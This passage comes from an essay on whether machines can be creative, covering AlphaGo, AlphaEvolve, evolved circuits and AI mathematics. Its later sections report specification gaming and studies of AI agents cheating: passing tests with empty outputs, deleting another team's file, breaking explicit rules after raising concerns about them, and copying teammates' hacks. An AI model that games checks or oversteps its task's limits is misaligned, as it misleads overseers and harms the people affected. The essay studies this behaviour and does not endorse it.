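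Stanley recommends abandoning objectives, but novelty search has a fixed objective too, because Lehman and Stanley chose the formula for scoring novelty and the system could not change it. The behaviours that score well change during a run, because places become familiar as the search reaches them. Lehman and Stanley also counted a run as a success only if a robot reached the goal. In Wiggins's terms, they changed the search strategy and kept the evaluation. Their results are good evidence that a search should not always head straight for its goal, but they don't show that the searcher needs a goal of its own.

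### Does a creative machine have to revise its own frame?

In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, Zeng (2026) sets ten requirements, most of which describe a cycle. The machine must represent its surroundings, select the part that matters, find out what is wrong there, intervene, observe the consequences and update what it knows. Then it must redraw the boundaries of the problem, which Zeng calls rescoping, and begin again.

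The AI agent in the earlier example has to make a slow program run twice as fast. Suppose it has been rewriting one routine with little success, and its measurements show that the program spends most of its time waiting for a distant server. It stops rewriting the routine and instead reduces the number of times the program contacts the server. The objective is the same, but the agent is now working on a different problem.

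Zeng explicitly allows a machine's purpose to come from outside, and does not require consciousness or humanlike intention. So the frame a machine must be able to revise is its view of the situation, and a machine with a fixed objective could do that. Zeng does not think power alone makes current AI agents genuinely creative.

Two of the ten requirements are ethical. Human values must shape what the machine attends to, and the machine must support a good life shared between people and machines. There are good reasons to want both, but they are odd tests of creativity, as the example of the ingenious torture device suggests.

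Franceschelli and Musolesi deny that language-model agents have transformational creativity. They distinguish interpolation, which fills the gaps between known examples, from extrapolation, which continues beyond them, and hyperpolation, which moves outside the dimensions along which the examples vary. They think transformation requires hyperpolation. They also argue that an agent could not escape its limits by writing new tools for itself, because the same language model would write the tools and they would inherit its limits.

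Franceschelli and Musolesi class one of their cases, a new formula in theoretical physics, as extrapolation. The language model GPT-5.2 simplified a series of expressions, found a pattern and proposed a general formula, which another version of the model proved. But the boundary between extrapolation and hyperpolation is as hard to draw as Boden's boundary between exploration and transformation. In the square puzzle, adding two junctions is extrapolation if the description already included the number of junctions, with a value of zero, and hyperpolation if it didn't include junctions at all.

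They also list results that would persuade them, including an unprecedented artistic style, a new programming paradigm and a new non-Euclidean geometry. This is a fairer test, because such a result would be impressive however we classified the steps. But most human artists and scientists would fail it. Even the AI mathematics from later in 2026 mostly answers questions that people had posed.

### Problems found while solving other problems

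People often find new problems while working on one that somebody gave them. Simon recalls that as a student in 1935 he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds because the subject suited his professor's research. The city had to divide its money between maintaining the playgrounds and paying the people who led activities there. Economics had taught Simon that officials would compare what one more dollar would achieve in each. Nobody was doing so, and on reflection he could not see how they could. He therefore began to ask how people decide when they cannot calculate the best choice. Fifty-two years later he wrote that he had never had to find another problem, because this one kept leading to smaller ones, about chess, puzzles and scientific discovery.

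Simon and Deepak Kulkarni wrote a program called KEKADA that imitates part of this. When a result conflicts with the program's predictions, the program searches for an explanation. Simon admitted that they had not worked out what the program would need to arrive at his own question of 1935.

A hard objective makes such discoveries more likely, because the solver cannot go straight to the answer and has to invent intermediate problems. The cathedral of Florence had plans for a dome by 1367, but no architect could meet the building committee's requirements until Filippo Brunelleschi started work in 1420. To build the dome the committee wanted, Brunelleschi had to work out how to do without the usual wooden framework underneath and how to lift the stone, for which he designed new hoists.

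Csikszentmihalyi himself lists eight works as the greatest achievements of Florentine art between 1400 and 1425, including the cathedral dome, and notes that the impetus for each came from a rich patron, a guild or the city. The merchants' guild even prescribed the scene for the contest that won Lorenzo Ghiberti the commission for the Baptistery doors. This counts against the view that creativity lies mainly in choosing the problem, although a sculptor commissioned to make a statue has more freedom than a mathematician asked to prove a given theorem.

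Liu divides creative work into finding the problem, finding methods and finding the solution, and suggests that the first two are also problems to be solved. On this account, BACON models only the last stage, but a program could in principle work on the others.

Inventing a subproblem is still different from recognising that it matters more than the original problem. In 1733 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines by assuming it was false and looking for a contradiction. He derived a series of strange theorems and finally rejected them as repugnant to the nature of the straight line. About a century later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky accepted theorems of this kind as a geometry in its own right. A program with the fixed objective of proving the postulate might have found Saccheri's theorems and discarded them as he did. To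 keep them, it would have needed a broader objective, such as AM's search for interesting mathematics, or a person to read through its failed attempts.

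## Where AlphaGo's new moves came from

The best move in Go follows from the rules before anybody plays it, just as Saccheri's strange theorems followed from his assumptions before he derived them. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The game involves no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. One could conclude that a program searching for good moves uncovers what the rules already contained and originates nothing.

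The argument that AlphaGo's moves were not new because the rules already allowed them would also apply to every human Go player, and to poets, since every possible sonnet is already among the possible arrangements of letters. Nobody could list all the sonnets or all the games of Go. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ games. To judge what a program contributed, we have to look at how it found a good move among so many possibilities, and how much of that process came from people.

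### How AlphaGo chose a move

The company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which in October 2015 became the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. It won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training:

1. A *policy network* learned to imitate people. Engineers showed it 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an online server, and adjusted it to give a higher probability to the move the person had played. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the person's up to 57 per cent of the time.
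2. A copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself for a day. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and each adjustment made the moves of the winning side more likely. The copy then won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network that only imitated people.
3. A *value network* learned to look at a position and predict who would win. It trained on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game, because a network trained on whole games had memorised their results.

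During a match, AlphaGo combines these networks with a search. It builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows the tree move by move until it reaches a position AlphaGo has not evaluated. AlphaGo scores that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end. It then adds the score to the record of every move that led there.

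At each step down the tree, AlphaGo takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the *prior*, the probability that the imitating network assigned to the move before any search. N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried this move there, and c is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 5. Everything after Q is a bonus that is larger for moves a person would likely play and shrinks each time the search tries the move.

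Suppose the search has visited a position 10,000 times and spent nearly all of those visits on a favourite move with a prior of 0.4. The favourite looked good at first, but its average value has fallen to 0, which means an even game. Another move has a prior of 0.0001. The search has never tried it, so its value also counts as 0.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
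| Favourite | 0.4 | Nearly 10,000 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely move, untried | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unlikely move after one even result | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Unlikely move after two even results | 0.0001 | 2 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The unlikely move now has the higher score, so the search tries it. If it leads to an even game twice, the search goes back to the favourite. But if the first result is a promising 0.3, the move's score rises to 0.325 and the search keeps returning to it. If the favourite's average had stayed above 0.03, the search would not have tried the unlikely move.

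When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a high average from a few visits may be luck. The unlikely move would have to keep getting good results for about 10,000 more visits to overtake the favourite. If the most visited move doesn't also have the best average, the program searches for longer.

The priors came from the network trained to imitate people, although the copy trained further through self-play was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the imitation network, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the self-play network favours a single move. AlphaGo therefore drew on human games for many of the moves it considered and on self-play for much of its evaluation of them. Combining the two also made the search efficient. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times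 fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### Move 37

In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge instead of the usual fourth, which lets the opponent take more territory underneath. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) explains that the move went against a proverb recommending the third line for territory and the fourth for influence over the rest of the board.

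Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind since his defeat, also found it odd, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the stones already on the board, and he kept calling it beautiful. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind, and the program was surely creative. Google DeepMind quotes his statement on its AlphaGo page.

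Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The unlikely move in the table has the same prior, though the other numbers there are invented. AlphaGo's training on human games therefore weighed heavily against the move. The program played it because its simulations of the move kept giving good results, and those simulations relied on a value network that had learned from self-play. This is good evidence that AlphaGo was not simply copying. The move may still have owed something to people, because self-play started from the network that imitated human players, and the fast playouts also used patterns learned from human games.

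A low probability doesn't make a move impressive, since a beginner's blunder can be just as unlikely. People also find rare good moves. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same 1 in 10,000 chance by Google's estimate, and it led to his only win. AlphaGo's selection rule may help explain why it responded so badly. The search first tries a move with such a small prior only after thousands of visits to the position, and positions a few moves ahead get fewer visits than the one on the board.

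The quality of move 37 is harder to judge. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), who runs DeepMind, calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. Others were less sure at the time. According to the American Go E-Journal, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was high from about the middle of the game, but professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches after the move. Lee was short of time towards the end and seemed to stumble, so he may have lost the game then rather than at move 37.

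Later programs provide a check on the move that was not available in 2016. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer and stronger program, would have made one other exchange of moves and then played the same shoulder hit. So the move was probably good, and other programs could find it too. But KataGo also learned by self-play, and programs that learn in similar ways may share mistakes. Budd and Scarfe describe how researchers led by Adam Gleave trained an opponent that played Go badly but beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games by getting it to make serious blunders.

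Even if another program would play move 37, Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo was not bound to find it, because training involves chance. For example, AlphaGo picked its earlier opponents and many of its practice moves at random, so a second AlphaGo trained the same way might have played something else. A player's history, whether the player is a program or a human, therefore helps determine whether it finds the move, although the rules of Go determine if the move is good.

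### A program without human games

DeepMind's next program removed most of the human contribution. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started by playing at random and never saw a human game. It had one network, which both suggested moves and predicted the winner, and it improved by repeating a loop:

1. The program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search before each move.
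2. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggested, so the program adjusts the network to suggest those moves next time.
3. It also adjusts the network to predict the winners of these games more accurately.
4. The improved network guides the next searches, which find better moves again.

The engineers mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the priors at the start of each search to keep the program from settling too early on a few moves. Any legal move could then be tried during training.

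After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day.

AlphaGo Zero also worked out much of what people already knew about Go, including several standard corner sequences (*joseki*) that it had never seen. After 47 hours, its most common choice in the corner was an invasion that professionals also play, and it later came to prefer a variation they did not know. In Boden's terms, the familiar sequences were new to the program, and the later variation was new in history. The program was slow to learn ladders, though, which are long chains of threatened captures that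 human beginners learn early.

The new corner sequences can't have come from human training data, because there was none. People did supply the rules, a way of scoring, a network that suited the grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. None of this specifies how to play in a corner. People had known the rules for thousands of years without finding those variations, so saying that the rules contained them explains very little.

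### What human players learned

AlphaGo's style soon spread. Google DeepMind (2017) quotes the professional Zhou Ruiyang, who thought that nearly all players had been affected and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". Halina lists some of the habits that professionals began to study. AlphaGo often left a joseki before experts considered it finished, and played elsewhere. It crawled repeatedly along the second line, known in a proverb as the route to defeat, and it favoured early corner invasions.

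A company probably won't quote professionals who were unimpressed by its program, but there is other evidence that people learned from AlphaGo. Fan Hui rose from 633rd in the world to somewhere in the 300s during about five months of playing against it, though he is only one player, and practice against any much stronger opponent might have helped him. Budd and Scarfe also quote Tim Rocktäschel's team, who argue that people can improve their results against AlphaGo by studying its play, although the program keeps finding strategies that beat them.

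People have also learned from programs that attack other programs. A human expert used the trick that Gleave's team had found to consistently beat several superhuman Go programs. KataGo's developers trained it against such attacks, but new attacks still succeeded in 17.5 per cent of games.

Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, told reporters in 2017 that the previous year's AlphaGo had played much like a person but the new version played like "the God of Go", according to Fortune (2017). Ke lost all three games of his match against the new version that year. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his view that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The version that beat Ke was still far from perfect. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero beat a program of the same generation as that version by 89 games to 11.

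Philosophers disagree about which of Boden's types of creativity this was. Halina thinks that AlphaGo was responsible for transformational creativity in Go, the type that changes a way of thinking. Budd and Scarfe count move 37 as a creative discovery that originated in AlphaGo, but they call it exploratory because the program never went beyond the rules of the game.

Halina follows Boden in defining a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that some social group knows and values. Here the group is human players, whose ideas about good play did change. Budd and Scarfe instead take the space to be everything the rules allow, which stayed the same. AlphaGo had no proverb about the second line to give up, only a low prior for moves there, and AlphaGo Zero did not start with even that. Kekulé, by contrast, had to give up an assumption of his own. It seems fairest to say that the programs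 explored, and that people then transformed their way of thinking about Go because of what the programs found.

### From moves to programs

Researchers have since used a similar combination of suggestion and testing to search for computer programs, with a language model making the suggestions. DeepMind's FunSearch found new solutions in 2024 to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying in a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in 2025. Budd and Scarfe's account of it comes down to four steps:

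1. A person provides a starting program and an automatic test that scores any program for the task.
2. Several language models suggest changes to the program.
3. The system runs the new versions and scores them.
4. It uses the best versions in the next request to the language models, and repeats.

The language models correspond roughly to AlphaGo's policy network, since both learned from what people had done. The test corresponds to the value network but can be much more reliable. AlphaGo's value network could only estimate whether a position was winning, while a computer can check exactly whether a method for multiplying numbers gives the right answer.

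AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way of multiplying matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, in graphics and in neural networks for instance, and for large ones the multiplications cost more than the additions. A smaller problem shows how rearranging a calculation can save some. Suppose you need both ac − bd and ad + bc. Done directly, this takes four multiplications. But you can work out ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), and then use

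ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

That takes three multiplications and a few extra additions.

The usual method for multiplying two 2-by-2 tables of numbers takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 table is a 2-by-2 table whose entries are themselves 2-by-2 tables, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. Among methods that can be reused on larger tables in this way, 49 remained the record for 4-by-4 tables until AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48.

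One multiplication out of 49 is a saving of only 2 per cent, but the saving grows each time the method is applied to a larger table:

| Size of table | Strassen's method | AlphaEvolve's method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 49 | 48 | 2% |
| 16 by 16 | 2,401 | 2,304 | 4% |
| 64 by 64 | 117,649 | 110,592 | 6% |
| 4,096 by 4,096 | 13.8 billion | 12.2 billion | 12% |

Hassabis calls this AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment". It is better evidence of a new and effective means than move 37, because anybody can count the multiplications and check the answer, and mathematicians had 56 years to find such a method.

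Budd and Scarfe are more cautious about who deserves the credit. They think that systems like AlphaEvolve produce more creative results than language models alone, but that the understanding behind those results comes from an external test that rejects bad suggestions. This overstates the test's role. Like the test in a search for proofs, it doesn't contain the answer. Its author supplied the knowledge that fewer multiplications would be better, but not a way to reduce them from 49 to 48.

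Other groups have built similar systems. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, set a record for packing circles. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt used the idea on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to apply the same change to a new grid. He had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs and kept those that reproduced every change in the examples. This solved half of the public puzzles. In December 2025 the company Poetiq used a broadly similar method to become the first to pass 50 per cent on a harder version. It did better than Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, at half the cost.

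### Evidence that could change people's minds

People who count finding new means as creativity can cite move 37, but AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and AlphaEvolve's programs are stronger evidence, because a single move could have been luck. Their case would be weaker if later analysis showed that AlphaGo's unusual moves were bad and that it had won in spite of them. If somebody found move 37 in an old record of a similar position, the move would still have been new to AlphaGo, but not new in history.

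Results like these will be less persuasive to people who think creativity requires an agent with its own purposes. AlphaGo's training counted a half-point win the same as a crushing victory, and the program had no aim besides winning. Runco, who thinks creativity requires authenticity and intention, calls AI output "pseudo-creativity" because the process is so unlike ours. Budd and Scarfe reply, drawing on a remark by Richard Feynman, that a jet flies by a very different process from an albatross, but nobody calls it pseudo-flight.

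That answer rebuts the complaint about unusual processes but doesn't meet the demand for a purpose, because a jet doesn't choose where to fly. More relevant evidence would be a Go program that gave up some of its chance of winning to try a line it found interesting, without ever having been rewarded for doing so. Even then, one would have to rule out a side effect of training, such as one caused by the random noise in AlphaGo Zero's practice games.

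The third group, who look for creativity in the choice of problem, can grant that these programs are brilliant and still say people did the important part. Stanley has said, "There's nothing really insightful or interesting about just doing objective optimization". AlphaEvolve's developers themselves describe a back-and-forth in which people ask a question, study the system's answer and learn to ask a better one.

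Self-play makes the division less clear, because AlphaGo Zero created its own difficulties as it improved. Each version had to deal with the strengths of the previous one, and no engineer planned the sequence of problems it would face. Rocktäschel's team also counts the original AlphaGo as open-ended. Still, everything these programs learned was about winning at Go.

Hassabis partly agrees with this group. He writes that true invention would require a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. But if DeepMind asked a program for such a game and got one, people would have set that objective too. Those who care about problem finding would then have to decide whether "invent a game worth studying" leaves enough open for the program's work to count as problem finding. The program would also need some way to judge its games, and people needed centuries of play to learn how good a game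 Go is.

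## Solutions that met the objective and surprised its author

In Go, the objective is exactly what people want from the program, since a program that wins has played well. Most objectives only approximate what people want. An engineer who wants a robot to walk may reward it for the distance it covers, and a robot can cover distance in ways the engineer never considered. The same procedure finds both ingenious ways and useless ones.

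Many of the best examples come from evolutionary programs like the one in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment. These programs score candidates using a measure called a *fitness function*. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 accounts of such programs surprising the people who ran them, choosing the most striking of 90 submissions. The collection therefore shows that these surprises can happen, but not how often.

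### Better than anyone expected

One experiment evolved small programs to follow a trail of food. A program scored for each part of the trail it reached and lost a little for stepping off. It could sense food underneath it and whether the trail turned, but not where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best program to take one step too many. But one program got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end. A fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length.

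In another project, Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. Their program varied how much of the time each foot touched the ground and searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination. The team assumed the robot could not walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

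Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip with small cells that software could rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed only 100 cells and no clock, though a clock would have made the task easy. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the waves the circuit had to time, and many people thought the task impossible.

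The computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. Apart from some constants, the score was

fitness = | average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |.

Thompson chose the constants so that a circuit that passed its input straight through would score zero. Without them, the search got stuck on that useless design. None of the 50 random circuits the search started with could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, or roughly 200,000 trials, the best circuit worked without visible errors.

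Only 32 cells affected the circuit's performance. A few of these had no connection that could carry a signal to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had intended the cells to work as logic gates, which are either on or off. Engineers normally keep to that because it makes circuits possible to understand, but the evolved circuit also used other physical behaviour of the transistors.

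That made the circuit sensitive to its surroundings, though less so than people often report. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature, but according to Thompson, it worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved and became unreliable outside that range. On a different part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

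An evolved antenna went into space in March 2006 on NASA's three small ST5 satellites. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how their program built an antenna from simple instructions, such as adding a piece of wire or turning before adding the next. The score combined penalties for reflecting power back to the transmitter and for sending a weak or uneven signal at the required angles. For the final version, the engineers limited the antenna in advance to a single unbranched wire. The result looks like a bent paper clip, and the team thought expert designers would probably not have come up with it.

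A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. On a mock-up of the satellite, which carries two antennas, two of the contractor's reached 38 per cent efficiency, one of each kind reached 80 per cent, and two evolved ones reached 93 per cent. When NASA then changed the orbit, and therefore the requirements, the team had a new design within a month. The evolved antenna clearly worked well, though the figures compare it with one contractor's design, not with the best that people could do.

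### The same procedure with an unwelcome result

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to get further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature collapse before he started measuring.

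Changing the score doesn't always help. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on how high their centre of gravity got, and some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked up their foot as they toppled over.

Researchers call it *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, when a system satisfies the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. The same procedure produced both the falling creatures and the antenna. It uses only the score, so it cannot distinguish an invention from a loophole. The antenna was useful because its score measured most of what NASA wanted.

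GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by altering its code and favouring versions that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers came out in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list every time, which passed because the tests didn't check whether any numbers were missing.

The test only checked that no number in the list was larger than the one after it. An empty list contains no numbers, so it cannot break that rule. A program that always returned "1, 2, 3" would have passed too. Both would fail a test that also required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but that requirement is so obvious to a person that it is easy to leave out.

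### How often AI agents cheat

AI agents built on language models also game their tasks, and several groups measured how often in 2026. In December the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

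| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8, so small differences near the top mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

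Gray Swan's idea of cheating is broader than specification gaming because it includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Deleting the file did free up the space, but it was not inventive.

The rates are therefore poor evidence about creativity, even where they are good evidence about behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents heard that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated, but an agent that copies a teammate's trick hasn't found a new means to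 the objective.

Some test designs rule out surprise altogether because the author plants the loopholes that the agent finds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to coding tasks so that a computer can reliably detect when an agent uses one, without relying on human inspectors or another language model, both of which make mistakes.

### Inventive, or merely literal?

One can read the evolved designs as straightforward creativity. Nobody supplied the idea of walking on elbows or counting steps, and both ideas worked. This meets the standard definition of creativity, which Lehman and colleagues adopt. They also point out that people call lawyers creative for finding loopholes.

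A sceptic can answer that the programs merely optimised the objective as written, and that they look inventive only to people who know the unwritten constraints. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement and beat the best known designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The program had no information about what size a lens should be, so it had no assumption to overcome.

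The sceptic is right that surprise tells us about the observer's assumptions. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the well-known design in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, steering the robot towards the light. Many of the robots spun their way there instead. It turned out that a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, while the well-known design needs a delicate balance and is rare. The program had found the easy answer, which looked odd only to people who had learned the other one. (Spinning also worked better at high speed, so the odd answer was a good one.)

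But dropping an assumption only makes a solution possible, and somebody or something still has to find it. The settings of Thompson's chip were a string of 1,800 ones and zeros, which allows about 10⁵⁴² different circuits. An engineer who took the task literally and was willing to use any circuit would be hardly any closer to finding one that worked. By contrast, a program could pass GenProg's sorting test just by returning an empty list. The sceptic's argument therefore explains away the empty list much better than it does the circuit.

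The two also differ in value. The empty list was perfectly effective by the stated objective but worthless by what the author wanted, and so were the creatures that fell over. In Livingston's view, a creative thing is an effective means to its intended end, which would make the empty list a failure, because the researchers intended to get a sorted list. The circuit and the antenna are effective by either measure.

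### Knowing the rule and setting it aside

GenProg received only a score, so it had no way to represent what its users wanted. A language model receives the request in words and has learned from a great deal of text about what people mean by such requests, so it may represent the intended constraint and still break it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for this kind of behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the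 rules but made exceptions.

This looks quite different from the empty list. Still, a model could write about a rule without the rule influencing what it does next. A better test is to state the rule more clearly, keep the scoring the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. GenProg's behaviour wouldn't change, because it doesn't take instructions as input.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested each of 22 models on each of 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, which gave 1,518 runs to audit. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent as the instructions became stricter, so the wording clearly affected what the models did. Not knowing the rule might excuse some of the cheating when the instructions omitted it, but hardly excuses the cheating that continued after they stated it explicitly.

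However, the strictest instructions also warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, so a system that aimed only to pass, with no regard for the rule itself, would also have cheated less. Vaid's experiments have a similar ambiguity. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, while a smaller majority copied the same cheat labelled as rejected. An agent could take "rejected" to mean that the cheat is against the rules, or just that it doesn't work.

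A cleaner experiment would offer two shortcuts that are equally easy and certain to pass. Some agents would read that the first is forbidden, and others that the second is. If their choices depended on which shortcut was forbidden, they would have to be representing the prohibition, because nothing else would differ between the groups. The experimenters could then make the honest method harder. Agents that avoided the forbidden shortcut when the honest method was easy, but took it when the honest method was hard, would be setting aside a rule they could otherwise follow. A system that had never represented the rule would be equally likely to use either shortcut, however hard the honest method was.

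Asking the agents afterwards is less informative. The Next Web reports that when AISI asked models whether they had cheated, their answers described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. The other answers could mean that the model never represented the rule, that it had produced an excuse for breaking it, or that it describes its own behaviour badly.

Knowing the rule does not make cheating more creative, since looking up a published answer takes no originality. But it could affect whether an agent deserves credit. Paul and Stokes argued that only an agent responsible for a thing can deserve praise for its creativity. Understanding a rule is only part of being responsible, but anyone who blames an AI agent for knowingly breaking one already treats it as responsible to some degree. They would need a further reason to deny it credit for an honest solution that nobody had thought of.

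## AI mathematics: problems set by people, methods found by machines

Mathematics leaves much less room for loopholes than the tasks that AI agents cheat on. A proof either establishes a statement or it doesn't, and if somebody writes it in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. Someone then only needs to confirm that the statement in the file is the intended one. People set the objective, often decades ago, and the solver may use any method.

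In 2026 AI systems repeatedly met such objectives. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted about three famous problems solved a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. The count comes from a Wikipedia list and is rough, but the change is too large to be an artifact of the list.

### More pairs than Erdős expected

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if the unit is chosen well. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, such as the point 1 across and 8 up, or the one 7 across and 4 down. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives nearly 8n pairs. Using 1,105 instead of 65 raises the 16 to 32, but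 the distance is longer, so the grid has to be bigger before most points have all 32.

Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better than the grid. He conjectured that once n is large enough, the number of pairs stays below n^1.001, or n to any other fixed power above 1. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system designed for mathematics.

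Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version with their comments: Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In outline, the construction works like this:

1. Replace the grid with a richer number system, in which each number has several coordinates and each coordinate is a point in a plane.
2. Choose the system so that it contains many numbers of size exactly 1 in every coordinate. These will serve as steps from one point to another.
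3. Take the points of the system that lie in a region of fixed size, and pair up those that are one step apart.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point, which gives a flat set of points in a single plane. Each step still has length 1, so the pairs survive.
5. Repeat with systems that have more and more coordinates.

To see why the last step matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of steps by 2. With f coordinates there are n = 100^f points, and each has about 2^f = n^0.15 partners. The number of pairs then grows like n^1.15, which is faster than the grid's number of pairs grows. In the published example the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Erdős's conjecture covered every exponent above 1, so one exception is enough to refute it.

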